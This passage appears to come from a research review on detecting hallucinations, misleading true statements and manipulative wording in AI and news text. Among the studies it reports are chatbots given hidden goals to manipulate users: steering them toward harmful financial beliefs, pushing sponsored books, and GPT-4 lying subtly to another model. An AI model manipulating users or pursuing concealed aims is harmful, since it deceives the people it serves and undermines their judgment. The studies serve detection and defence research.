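The tests selected their texts differently, which could explain why this result seems to contradict those on subtle rewrites. Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as exploitative only if both labelling models detected the exploitation, so replies subtle enough to be missed were not among the cases to be found. Persuaficial kept every subtle rewrite. In the newer test, the instruction to hide the goal cut the share of the open models' replies that pushed it from 54% to 26%. The result shows that a trained detector can find exploitation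 that remains visible after an attempt to hide it, but it doesn't show how much becomes invisible.

It was much harder to tell whether a push came from a hidden goal or from the model's own preference. On hidden-goal replies, the fine-tuned detectors ranked pairs correctly 61% of the time for open models and 53% for commercial ones, which is close to guessing. Two people who judged 50 replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Adding hidden-goal replies to the training data raised the result for commercial models from 53% to 84%. Without such training, the detectors scored 88% when the assistant hid its goal by writing like a caring friend, but 48% when it gave only plain facts.

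The team also replaced the customer's statement with its opposite and left the reply unchanged. For example, they changed "Money is extremely tight for me right now" to a statement that money was not an issue. In 4,226 cases, this changed whether the reply counted as exploitative. On these cases, a detector that read both the message and the reply was right 96% of the time, while one that read only the reply could do no better than chance. Highlighting words in the reply alone therefore could not have distinguished the two versions.

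## Detecting misleading words: invented details and true statements that mislead

Language models sometimes invent names, dates and figures. Word-level detection suits these errors because a detector can highlight the few characters of an invented date. A text can also mislead when every statement in it is true, and such texts often contain no word to mark. The 2024 preprint by Nijodo and colleagues groups both problems into one class of "misleading" words, although the two problems need different methods.

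### The Mu-SHROOM competition

Researchers call content that a model has made up a hallucination. In SemEval-2025 Task 3, known as Mu-SHROOM, systems had to mark the hallucinated spans in answers that language models wrote in 14 languages. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a report by one of the teams, describes two sets of reference labels. The hard labels contain the spans that more than half of the annotators marked, while the soft labels contain every span that at least one annotator marked.

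Suppose a model writes "The Selwick Bridge opened in 1931", but the bridge really opened in 1934. One annotator marks "1931", another marks "in 1931" and a third marks "opened in 1931". The hard label is "in 1931", because at least two of the three annotators marked each of those words.

The competition scored hard labels by intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both the system and the reference marked, divided by the number that either marked. A system that marks only "1931" shares 4 of 7 characters, so its IoU is 0.57. For a single answer, F1 over characters equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which gives 0.73 here. The same partly correct spans therefore score lower on IoU than on F1.

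A rule that marks the whole sentence has an IoU of 7/34, or 0.21. Whenever an answer contains a hallucination, the rule's IoU equals the share of the answer that is hallucinated. That share varied between the languages in Mu-SHROOM, so the same IoU can be a good result in one language and a poor one in another. If annotators marked half of a typical answer, a system with an IoU of 0.5 would be no better than marking everything.

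Annotators often disagreed about which words to mark, even though the task concerned facts. The bridge example shows one reason. All three annotators know that the year is wrong, but they choose different boundaries. For the soft labels, the competition used a rank correlation, which rewards a system for giving its highest scores to the characters that most annotators marked. An ideal system would rank "1931" above "in", and "in" above "opened".

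*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) continues the series with models that process images as well as text, in English, French, Italian and Chinese.

### Comparing an answer with its sources

The most direct way to find an invented detail is to look it up. The UCSC team's system for Mu-SHROOM did this in three steps, shown here for the bridge:

1. A program retrieves text about the question, such as an article that gives 1934 as the opening year.
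2. A language model compares the answer with the article and identifies the false content, "1931".
3. A program finds "1931" in the answer and marks its position.

The team also used a program to search for the best wording of the second step's prompt, and combined several systems by treating each one as an annotator.

Every step can fail. The search may return an article about a different bridge, and a true detail can look invented if it isn't in the retrieved text. The last step can misquote the text it is supposed to mark, as prompted detectors of persuasion techniques sometimes do.

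Many chatbots retrieve documents first and write their answer from them, so a detector can check the answer against those documents instead of searching for evidence. The usual test for this is RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. Annotators marked every span that the source contradicts or does not support. A correct fact that the model learned in training therefore counts as an error if it isn't in the source.

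Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, compared detectors on its 2,700 test answers. The scores are calculated over characters.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking everything (calculated) | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, reasoning first | 0.307 | 0.711 | 0.429 |
| o3, reasoning first | 0.438 | 0.632 | 0.518 |
| LettuceDetect-large, a trained tagger | 0.649 | 0.540 | 0.589 |
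| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.575 | 0.599 | 0.587 |
| SOPO, based on Qwen3-4B | 0.673 | 0.598 | 0.633 |

The first row uses the figure of 5.6% for the hallucinated share of RAGTruth, from *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026).

SOPO trains a small model to reason before it marks unsupported spans. When the model's spans match the labels poorly, a larger model writes comments on its reasoning and a guiding question, without revealing the answer. These hints raised the small model's score by about 0.03 over the 0.602 it reached with ordinary reinforcement learning. SOPO's recall of unsupported text was 0.65 in descriptions of data but only 0.46 in summaries. It did much better at deciding whether an answer contained any hallucination, with an F1 of 0.848.

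GPT-5 found more of the marked text than SOPO, but 69% of what it flagged was outside the annotators' spans. Some of those flags were probably right. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's original annotators missed many hallucinations, and that a new annotation of 408 test answers is substantially more complete. A fine-tuned detector can learn to miss the same hallucinations the annotators missed, which raises its score on their labels. The comparison therefore exaggerates how far GPT-5 is behind. OpenAI has also released stronger models since.

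Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, avoided missed spans by planting the errors themselves. They started from a correct answer, had a language model replace one or more details, and recorded where each replacement went. In a line of code, for example, they labeled only the invented function name. Their detector, a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.689 over all test answers and 0.60 on code. The best general-purpose model they tried on code, without fine-tuning, reached 0.22. On PsiloQA, an existing set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the detector's IoU for English was 0.724.

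Correct code often uses functions defined in another file, and a detector with access to only part of the program can't distinguish these from invented ones. To prevent these false alarms, the researchers added the missing definitions to the source text. Someone checking news articles would rarely have such a complete reference.

Planted errors are also easier to find than natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors that decide whether an answer contains a hallucination. On HaluEval, a collection of artificial errors, every detector had an F1 above 0.8, and a fine-tuned one reached 0.996. On errors that models made on their own, all five stayed below 0.7. F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower with sources longer than 5,000 characters than with short ones. Nearly half of the answers on which Kovács and colleagues' detector scored 0.689 come from collections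 with planted errors, so it would probably score lower on natural errors alone.

### Reading the model's activations

A detector can also look inside a model for signs that it is inventing details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations that a model computes for each token. A probe can flag an invented name while the model is still writing the sentence, without looking anything up.

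To create the labels, the team had Llama and other open models write long answers full of names, dates and citations, and then had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet look up each of these details on the web. The team treated a detail as invented if Claude found that the evidence did not support it or was insufficient.

The simplest probe takes the vector h that the model has computed for a token near its last layer and calculates

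p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe learns a constant b and a list of weights w, with one weight for each number in the vector. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the products and b. The function σ then turns the sum into a value p between 0 and 1. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but if a vector had only three, (2, 1, 0), with weights (1, −0.5, 3) and b = −0.5, the sum would be 2 − 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 1, and p would be 0.73.

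Often only part of a detail is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be in the last two digits. The probe therefore learns mainly from the label of every token early in training, and later mainly from the highest token score in each span, which should be high for an invented detail and low for a correct one. In testing, a detail also gets the score of its highest-scoring token.

The table gives results for answers by Llama 3.3 70B. AUC is the probability that an invented detail gets a higher score than a correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. The other columns show how many invented details each method finds when it also flags 10% of the correct ones.

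| Method | AUC, general facts | Found | AUC, medicine | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe that also adjusts the model | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

Perplexity, which is based on surprisal, one of the signals in the 2024 preprint, missed 70% of the invented details in the general answers. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning differs between several versions written by the model. The probes did clearly better than both, and their results held up on medical questions absent from their training data.

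Whether 72% is good enough depends on how much the model invents. If 20 of 100 details are invented, the best probe finds about 14 and wrongly flags 8. If only 5 are invented, it finds 3 or 4 and wrongly flags 9 or 10.

These figures are approximate because Claude's labels contain errors. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 details. When the team planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Some of the probe's apparent false alarms may therefore be invented details that Claude missed, and some of its apparent successes may be correct details that Claude wrongly flagged.

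On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. All probes were also worse at detecting errors in text written by larger models, possibly because a small model can't distinguish errors from facts that only a larger model has learned.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a probe score got too high and having it answer "I don't know" instead. On a set of difficult factual questions, reducing the error rate meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They consider the method not yet reliable enough for practical use.

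Companies don't normally let outsiders read the activations of commercial models. But a probe trained on one open model lost only about 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC on text written by another, so a researcher can run any text through an open model and apply the probe there. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) took this approach and found that the open model can be small. On RAGTruth, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.819 for one with 8 billion.

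Later work has varied the design. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results from a small neural network than from a weighted sum. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to group tokens into names and other entities, and a second to detect which entities are invented.

All these methods work best when the error has a clear location. Suppose a model writes "Clara Voss designed the Selwick Bridge", and both the engineer and the bridge exist, but someone else designed it. Annotators could reasonably mark her name, the bridge or the whole sentence. Obeso and colleagues call such errors relational and describe them as the main limitation of their approach. When no single name was wrong, their labels sometimes covered a whole phrase.

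The probes may still react to such errors. They were not trained on mathematics, but the highest token score in a solution separated right from wrong solutions with an AUC of 0.875. A high score can therefore indicate that a text contains an error, even when it doesn't show where the error is.

### True sentences and a missing comparison

Consider a short news item:

"Selwick Hospital began a new hand-washing programme in January. Over the next twelve months, infections among its patients fell by 20%. The programme cost £90,000."

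Suppose that all three sentences are true. Most readers will conclude that the programme prevented infections. But if infections fell by 24% at similar hospitals without such a programme, the fall at Selwick is no evidence that the programme worked.

None of the detectors described so far would find anything in this item. It has no emotive words for a persuasion-technique tagger to mark and no invented details for a probe to detect, and a program that compares it with the hospital's records would find support for every figure. All three would be correct by the standard they were trained or built for.

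Adding one sentence, without changing the original words, would stop the item from misleading: "At similar hospitals without the programme, infections fell by 24%." A detector that marked "fell by 20%" as misleading would therefore be right only when that sentence was missing. Jiang and colleagues' customer service replies were similar, since the same reply counted as exploitative or harmless depending on what the customer had written.

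Cherry-picking works in much the same way, except that the writer selects a favourable case. If infections fell by half on Ward 3 and rose on the other four wards, "Infections on Ward 3 fell by half" is true. A detector could highlight "Ward 3" as the selected case. But an honest report about Ward 3 would use the same words, so the detector needs the figures for the other wards to tell the two apart.

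Some implications have a trigger word that a detector could mark. In "The director has stopped accepting gifts from suppliers", the word "stopped" implies that she used to accept them. The detector would still need evidence of whether she ever did. Other implications have no trigger word. In "He collapsed two days after taking the tablets", the word "after" gives only the order of events, and readers infer that the tablets caused the collapse.

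### Experiments on finding what is missing

Omissions are easiest to find when the missing fact is readily available. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studied previews of news stories, which can mislead people who don't read the article. Two experts identified five common causes, and a language model assigned one to each misleading preview. It attributed 67% of them to missing background or conditions. The previews usually kept to the article's topic but changed what the story seemed to imply, and adding the missing background was often enough to correct them.

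A detector can find what a preview left out by reading the full article, but for the hospital story it would have to find the other hospitals' figures elsewhere. OmiGraph, the system in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), compares an article with related coverage. It uses a language model to identify what the article omits and the possible purpose of the omission, then uses the result to judge whether the article is misinformation. The paper lists eight types of omission, including leaving out comparative data, as the hospital story does.

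Credible news also omits things. One of the eight types, simplifying a complex issue, was more common in real news than in fake news. An omission is therefore no better a sign of misinformation than a persuasion technique, unless the detector can also judge whether the missing fact would change the reader's conclusion.

*Latent Causal Void* (2026) has a model write a sentence stating a fact the article leaves out, then uses that sentence to classify the article. The sentence could be more useful to readers than a highlighted phrase because it gives them a claim to check. But a system's accuracy in classifying articles doesn't show how often the facts it supplies are true, or whether they are the ones that matter. Measuring this would require a test in which people had already identified what each article left out.

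Yi tested how much models can work out from a claim and a brief description of its context, without the evidence the fact-checkers had. The models could often tell how readers would interpret a message, how emotional it was and what its author wanted. They were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when this depended on omitted information. Yi therefore recommends using such short inputs for a first analysis and for deciding what evidence to retrieve.

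A model can write misleading text without being told to deceive. In *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation*, Hou, Shi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 help a second model answer questions about a long text that the second model could not read in full. When GPT-4 knew the right answer and was told to lie subtly, the second model's accuracy was 3.6 to 7 percentage points lower than with truthful help. When GPT-4 was given a wrong answer labelled as correct and told to be helpful, accuracy was 15.2 to 23 points lower.

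A detector that looks for signs of intent to deceive could miss the second kind of help, which did more damage. Giving the other model part of the original text reduced the harm, which again suggests that outside evidence is better protection than the wording of the reply. The models that received the help were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the numbers may not apply to people or newer models.

### The vaccine study

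In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Allen, Watts and Rand estimated how much Facebook posts had reduced Americans' intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They estimated that posts that encouraged scepticism but were not flagged by fact-checkers had 46 times the impact of flagged misinformation, a figure quoted in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. This suggests that true but misleading text can matter more than false text.

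One example is a Chicago Tribune article whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". According to CIDRAP's *Study*, more than 50 million Facebook users viewed it, and it had over six times as many views as all flagged posts combined.

Like the hospital story, the headline lacks a comparison. Suppose that 10 million people get a vaccine and that 8 in 1,000 people die each year with or without it. About 3,000 of them would die by coincidence within two weeks of their dose. A single death shortly after vaccination therefore can't show that the vaccine is dangerous, though it can be a good reason to investigate. No word in the headline is false, so a detector would have nothing to correct.

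The estimate of 46 combines the number of people who saw a post with the effect on each of them. Flagged posts had a larger effect per view, as MIT Sloan (2024) points out, but far fewer people saw them, so the size of the estimate comes almost entirely from exposure. For example, if an unflagged post had a third of a flagged post's effect per view, it would need 138 times as many views to have 46 times the impact.

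The figure is uncertain because it depends on several assumptions. The effects per view come from experiments in which people stated their intentions, and the researchers used these results to predict the effects of posts they had not tested. People don't always do what they intend, so the researchers' exploratory calculation that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without this content is even less certain.

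Unflagged posts also aren't necessarily true, because fact-checkers can't examine every post. And flagged posts may have had few views partly because Facebook limited their spread, so false posts might have done more harm without moderation. Still, the study shows that a system that looks only for false statements would have missed most of the estimated harm.

VaccineNation reports that the best predictor of a story's negative influence was how strongly it implied that vaccines endanger health. A person can judge this from the whole story, and a language model might be able to as well. But an accurate report about a dangerous vaccine would imply the same thing, so deciding whether a story is misleading also requires evidence about the actual risk.

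### Which misleading text has words to mark

The table sorts the examples by what a detector could highlight and what it would need to know.

| Kind of text | Words to highlight | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail ("1931") | The detail | A source, or a model that knows the fact |
| Real things wrongly connected ("Clara Voss designed the Selwick Bridge") | Usually the whole statement | A source |
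| Implication with a trigger ("has stopped accepting gifts") | The trigger | A source for the implied claim |
| Selected case ("Ward 3") | The case chosen, though the words are innocent | Figures for the other cases |
| Missing comparison ("fell by 20%") | None | The comparison, and a judgment of what readers will conclude |

Only invented details are fully suited to word-level detection. The best detectors of 2026 still miss about 40% of the unsupported text on RAGTruth. Outside evidence can show whether an implied claim or a connection between two real things is correct.

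Evidence alone isn't enough to detect selected cases and missing comparisons, because every text leaves out almost everything known about its subject. The hospital story also omits the cost per patient and the brand of soap, but neither matters to whether the programme worked. Someone has to read the whole text, decide what conclusion readers would draw from it, and work out which missing fact would change it.

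## Whether flagged wording matches influence on readers

A detector can match annotators' spans well and still be of little use to readers, who may ignore the highlights or be persuaded by other words. In one experiment, flags on a manipulative chatbot's replies removed most of its influence, but the flags came from the chatbot's own plans, not from a detector. In other experiments from 2026, the amount of manipulative wording in a conversation poorly predicted how far people's beliefs moved.

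### A chat window that flags manipulation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes DISARM, an interface that marks manipulative language while a person chats with a language model. After the chatbot's third reply, a compulsory notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each reply that uses a manipulative tactic names the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking the reply highlights the phrase, names the tactic (such as flattery), and explains how it may affect the reader and what hidden aim it may serve. A summary shows the share of replies that used a tactic and describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

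The researchers tested DISARM on 488 people in the United States. Participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100. They then chose one of the topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest, and sent the chatbot seven to ten messages about it. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was instructed to steer them towards a harmful belief without revealing its aim. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it would nudge them towards high-risk decisions. The flags were shown to 238 participants, while the other 250 used an ordinary chat window.

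People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the flags and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. Adjusted for topic, the difference between the groups was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3), so the true reduction could be anything from about half of the shift to all of it.

People who saw the flags also rated the chatbot as less ethical and its advice as more biased, and they were less inclined to act on the advice. But fewer than 5% of their messages confronted the chatbot about its intentions, while 28% disputed what it had said and about 41% offered no resistance. These figures include messages sent before the first warning, probably about a third of the total, so people may have resisted more often after seeing it.

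### Where the flags came from

Before writing each reply, the chatbot chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and DISARM displayed that choice. The researchers designed it this way to test disclosure separately from any detector's accuracy, and they did not measure how often the flags were right. The chatbot could plan to flatter someone and then write a reply without any flattery, or use a second tactic it had not planned. The main reassurance is that none of the twelve people who tried an early version rejected a flag outright, and several said the flags matched what they had already sensed.

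The researchers had also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49). A language model agreed with them hardly more than by chance (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11), so the researchers gave up on this approach.

The 78% is therefore an estimate of how well flags can work when a system knows the chatbot's intentions. An outside detector would know much less. The customer service tests by Jiang and colleagues showed how hard it is to tell from a reply whether the chatbot has a hidden goal. A company could read its own chatbot's plans, but a company that has given its chatbot a hidden sales goal has little reason to show those plans to customers.

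### What the experiment leaves open

The chatbot in the experiment tried to manipulate every participant, so distrusting it was always the right response. Flags on random phrases might have worked just as well if they had made people equally suspicious. No group talked to an honest chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much good advice people would reject because of false flags.

One result suggests such a downside. At the end, the researchers told both groups what the chatbot had been doing and asked again about AI assistants in general. Agreement that assistants have their users' best interests in mind had fallen from 4.6 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale among people who had seen the flags, but had barely changed in the other group.

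Participants also got the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so the effect of the highlighting can't be separated from that of the general warning. Some may have guessed from the notice that the researchers expected them to resist, and moved the slider accordingly. A follow-up could give one group only the notice, another random highlights and a third correct highlights, and have each group talk to either an honest or a manipulative chatbot.

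The benefit probably also depends on how much manipulation people miss without help. In the early version, the chatbot was so blunt that testers recognised the manipulation themselves and had less reason to open the flags. The researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

### How often readers notice on their own

In their bookshop experiments, where chatbots steered people towards sponsored e-books, Salvi and colleagues also measured how often people notice persuasion unaided. The participants, regular e-book readers in the United States, browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, some using a search engine instead of a chatbot.

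Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had promoted. A participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
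| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, active persuasion with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with hidden intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The 17.9% is an average score, not a share of participants. Under active persuasion, 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, and the books they named were sponsored about 80% of the time. The score is therefore low mainly because most participants noticed no bias. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% noticed any. The score is closer to precision than recall, because a participant who named one sponsored book and missed several others got full marks.

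The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Even a 12-point fall would remove only about a third of the increase that active persuasion produced beyond the effect of placing the books first in the chat, far less than the 78% for DISARM.

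Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered that a book was sponsored without recognising the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. If so, DISARM may have worked better because it explained the tactics. But the two warnings also differed in tone, since "manipulative" is an accusation and "sponsored" describes an ordinary business practice. People choosing a book also had less reason to be on their guard, because a disappointing novel is a smaller risk than bad financial advice.

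### Predicting persuasion from word lists

If the words that detectors flag are the ones that influence people, a program that counts them should predict which texts persuade. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that could be used to test this. The tool scores English texts on 15 dimensions, grouped under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to reason include evidence and logic, appeals to character include authority and politeness, and appeals to emotion include sentiment, urgency and propaganda.

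The 15 dimensions are made up of 55 smaller features. For many of these, the team drew up a short list of words based on theories of persuasion, had a language model suggest more, and used human annotation to filter out unsuitable ones. Other features use existing dictionaries of emotional or concrete words, or rules that find numbers, web links and question marks. Some features only record whether a match occurs. Others depend on r, the number of matches per 100 tokens:

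score = 1 − e^(−r/2)

In a paragraph of 50 tokens, one match gives r = 2 and a score of 0.63, while four matches give r = 8 and a score of 0.98. A dimension's score is the average of its features' scores.

A user can trace every score back to particular words, but the lists don't account for how a phrase is used. "According to" is on the lists for evidence, authority and propaganda, so "According to the hospital, infections fell by 20%" counts towards all three. The sentence gets the same scores whether or not the figure is misleading. Gong and colleagues say that the index doesn't measure whether a claim is true or an argument is sound.

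The index works fairly well as a measure of wording. People compared pairs of texts, one with a high score on a dimension and one with a low score, and chose the one that showed that quality more strongly. Their choices matched the index in 86% of 289 comparisons.

To test whether the scores predict persuasion, the team trained a simple statistical model on the 55 features and tried it on four existing datasets, which define persuasion differently:

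| What counts as persuasive | Accuracy | Best fixed answer (calculated) | F1 | Always answering yes (calculated F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers found it the more convincing of two arguments | 0.775 | 0.52 | 0.768 | 0.65 |
| It had the higher quality rating of two arguments | 0.590 | 0.51 | 0.590 | 0.66 |
| It changed the view of someone on ChangeMyView | 0.585 | 0.52 | 0.588 | 0.69 |
| A reader's attitude rating improved by more than one point | 0.533 | 0.67 | 0.432 | 0.49 |

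Only the last dataset has ratings of people's attitudes from before and after they read an argument, and the index did worst on it. Of the arguments the index classed as persuasive, 36% had changed the reader's attitude, compared with 33% of all the arguments. Classing the same number as persuasive at random would give an F1 of 0.39, so the wording features added very little.

The problem also occurs without word lists. GPT-4o, without any training on the task, answered "persuasive" for almost every argument in this dataset. Whether a person changes their mind also depends on what they already believe and whom they trust, and neither is in the text.

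The score of 0.768 for crowdworkers' judgments is much better, but it may be somewhat inflated. The 11,650 pairs in that dataset come from only 1,052 arguments, so each argument appears in about 22 pairs. The team split the pairs at random, so nearly every argument in the test also appeared in training. Length was also one of the useful features, and a highlighter can't mark it. Still, the results suggest that wording predicts what readers find convincing better than it predicts whether they change their minds.

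Signs of evidence predicted success clearly on the first dataset and on ChangeMyView but only weakly on the other two. Words that address the reader or tell a personal story had a negative weight on all four datasets, although many guides to persuasion recommend them.

### Manipulative cues and changes in belief

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from manipulation detectors with measured changes in belief. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Depending on the group, the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, a benign one or none. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. GPT-4o then scored every conversation using the prompts from four earlier systems for judging manipulation and persuasion.

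Eight of the nine resulting scores were almost unrelated to the size of the belief change, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.14, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation.

Part of the reason may be that the measure of belief change was noisy. It counted movement both toward and away from the chatbot's aim, and people don't place a slider in the same spot twice. But the conversations did contain some information about the outcome. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict each person's new rating, the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.46 with the real ones.

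That figure isn't directly comparable to the others, because the model's input included each person's first rating, and people who start low have more room to rise. In the DISARM experiment, each extra point of initial belief lowered the expected shift by about a quarter of a point. This pattern alone would produce a correlation of about 0.2.

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. For one group, they gave the model a hidden goal and instructed it to use particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For a second group, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

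In the policy conversations, a language model judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies under the first prompt and 8.8% under the second. Both versions changed beliefs more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other despite the gap in cues. In both finance and health, the explicit instruction to manipulate made the model more effective on at least one measure, but the team did not count cues in those conversations.

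People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it raised doubts about their surroundings or disparaged a group. These are correlations, and the team did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may also appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would link such appeals to failure even if they were somewhat persuasive. Either way, flagging appeals to fear would not have identified the conversations that changed people's minds.

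Correct flags can also be of little use for judging influence. In the bookshop, superlatives and emotional praise were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. But they had no significant association with what people chose, because nearly every sponsored book got them. A tagger for loaded language would have flagged both the pitches that succeeded and those that failed.

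The wording still mattered, since differences in eleven tactics, such as praising a book or adding caveats about its rivals, statistically accounted for 57% of the gap between open and hidden persuasion. Measures from LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories, accounted for 74%, mainly because of differences in length. But all these measures depend on comparing descriptions, and a word-level detector doesn't do that.

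### When the facts do the persuading

Plain factual claims may influence readers more than any of the wording that detectors flag. Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes chatbots persuasive about politics in a 2025 paper in *Science*. According to a summary by Akbulut and colleagues, the main factor was how rich in facts the replies were, while personalisation and model size mattered less. Akbulut and colleagues also cite experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which chatbots persuaded voters with relevant facts and evidence.

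If a chatbot argued for a new motorway with twenty neutrally worded statistics, a persuasion-technique tagger would mark almost nothing, even though the reply could be the most persuasive one it had processed. Flagging every factual claim would not solve this, because the best-documented reporting would then get the most highlights.

The Persuasion Index offers only a weak test of this finding. Its evidence dimension counts numbers, sources and names, which makes it the closest of its 15 dimensions to a measure of factual density. That dimension had little weight in the dataset that recorded readers' attitudes before and after reading. But the index counts any number or name as evidence, however irrelevant, and those readers saw a single argument instead of having a conversation.

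Text can also influence readers by means other than facts. In the bookshop study, the chatbots used less analytical language for sponsored books than for the others, yet still persuaded most people. Someone choosing a novel has fewer facts to weigh than a voter considering a policy, so a detector tuned to the wording that persuades people in one setting could miss the wording that persuades them in the other.

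### Manipulation that fails

A defender of these detectors could reply that manipulative wording matters even when it doesn't work. If a chatbot falsely tells a customer that an offer ends tonight, it has tried to get around the customer's judgment, even if the customer ignores the claim. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm, as opposed to outcome harm, which depends on whether the person ends up worse off.

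Counting manipulative cues is also practical because developers can do it before releasing a model, when its effects on the public can't yet be observed. A tactic that fails in one experiment may also succeed elsewhere. In the Gemini tests, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries showed a significant difference in outcomes.

Detectors are useful for judging how a model behaves, whatever effect its wording has on readers. For example, it is useful to know that Gemini used manipulative cues in 8.8% of its policy replies when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. But the number of flags is a poor measure of harm. Some flags for fear will fall on accurate warnings, which help the reader decide and do no process harm, so a count of fear cues is at most a count of suspected manipulation.

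People can also object to influence that involves no manipulative wording. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for a dollar, then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In each of the three groups that had faced active persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, about one in seven of those who had first kept it. The share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had described every book neutrally but listed the sponsored ones first.

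## What the error rates mean for disinformation monitoring

Media monitors already run persuasion-technique detectors on large collections of news articles and social media posts. When propaganda is rare in a collection, even a modest false alarm rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. The harm from wrong flags depends on whether flagged texts are sent to a human reader, counted in a statistic, labeled or removed.

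### What monitors flag and publish

For *Carousel of Emotions*, Texty ran its detector on the summer 2024 posts of 100 popular Telegram channels, half in the news category and half in politics. The model checked every post longer than 100 characters for ten techniques. Texty published the share of flagged posts for each named channel and sorted the channels into groups such as bloggers, state sources and pro-Russian channels. Its charts of single techniques cover only the five that the model recognised best, with similar ones merged. They show, for example, that 67% of posts from the Russian channel Rezident aimed to spread fear or doubt.

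People labelled and reviewed the posts used to train the model. A focus group of Ukrainian journalists, editors and analysts also discussed which techniques are justified during the war. But Texty's published method does not include a human check of the model's flags on the 100 channels. Texty tells readers that it judged the posts' language, not their content.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) works on a much larger scale. Its Europe Media Monitor processes about 500,000 web pages a day in 80 languages, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Scientific background*, a page on the Commission's website. The same page lists technique detection as current research. The JRC also offers the public an online detection tool, and it trained the tool's models on 1,612 news articles in six languages, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Dataset and model*.

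Analysts at the Joint Research Centre (JRC) publish some results in reports written with the European Science-Media Hub, a service of the European Parliament. One of these, *Monitoring Climate Change and COP28 in European Online News Media* (2024), compares mainstream media with 460 "unverified" sources, which fact-checkers and other experts had identified as frequent spreaders of false or misleading information. It reports that the use of persuasion techniques was 65% in the unverified sources and 40% in mainstream media, but does not state whether these are percentages of articles or of something else. Loaded language was the most common technique in both. The unverified sources also relied on name calling, while mainstream media appealed to fear, authority and values.

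The report gives these totals without the marked passages and doesn't say whether anyone checked the labels. It estimates that the JRC's sentiment model is 60% to 70% accurate and advises caution with that model's results, but gives no error rate for technique detection.

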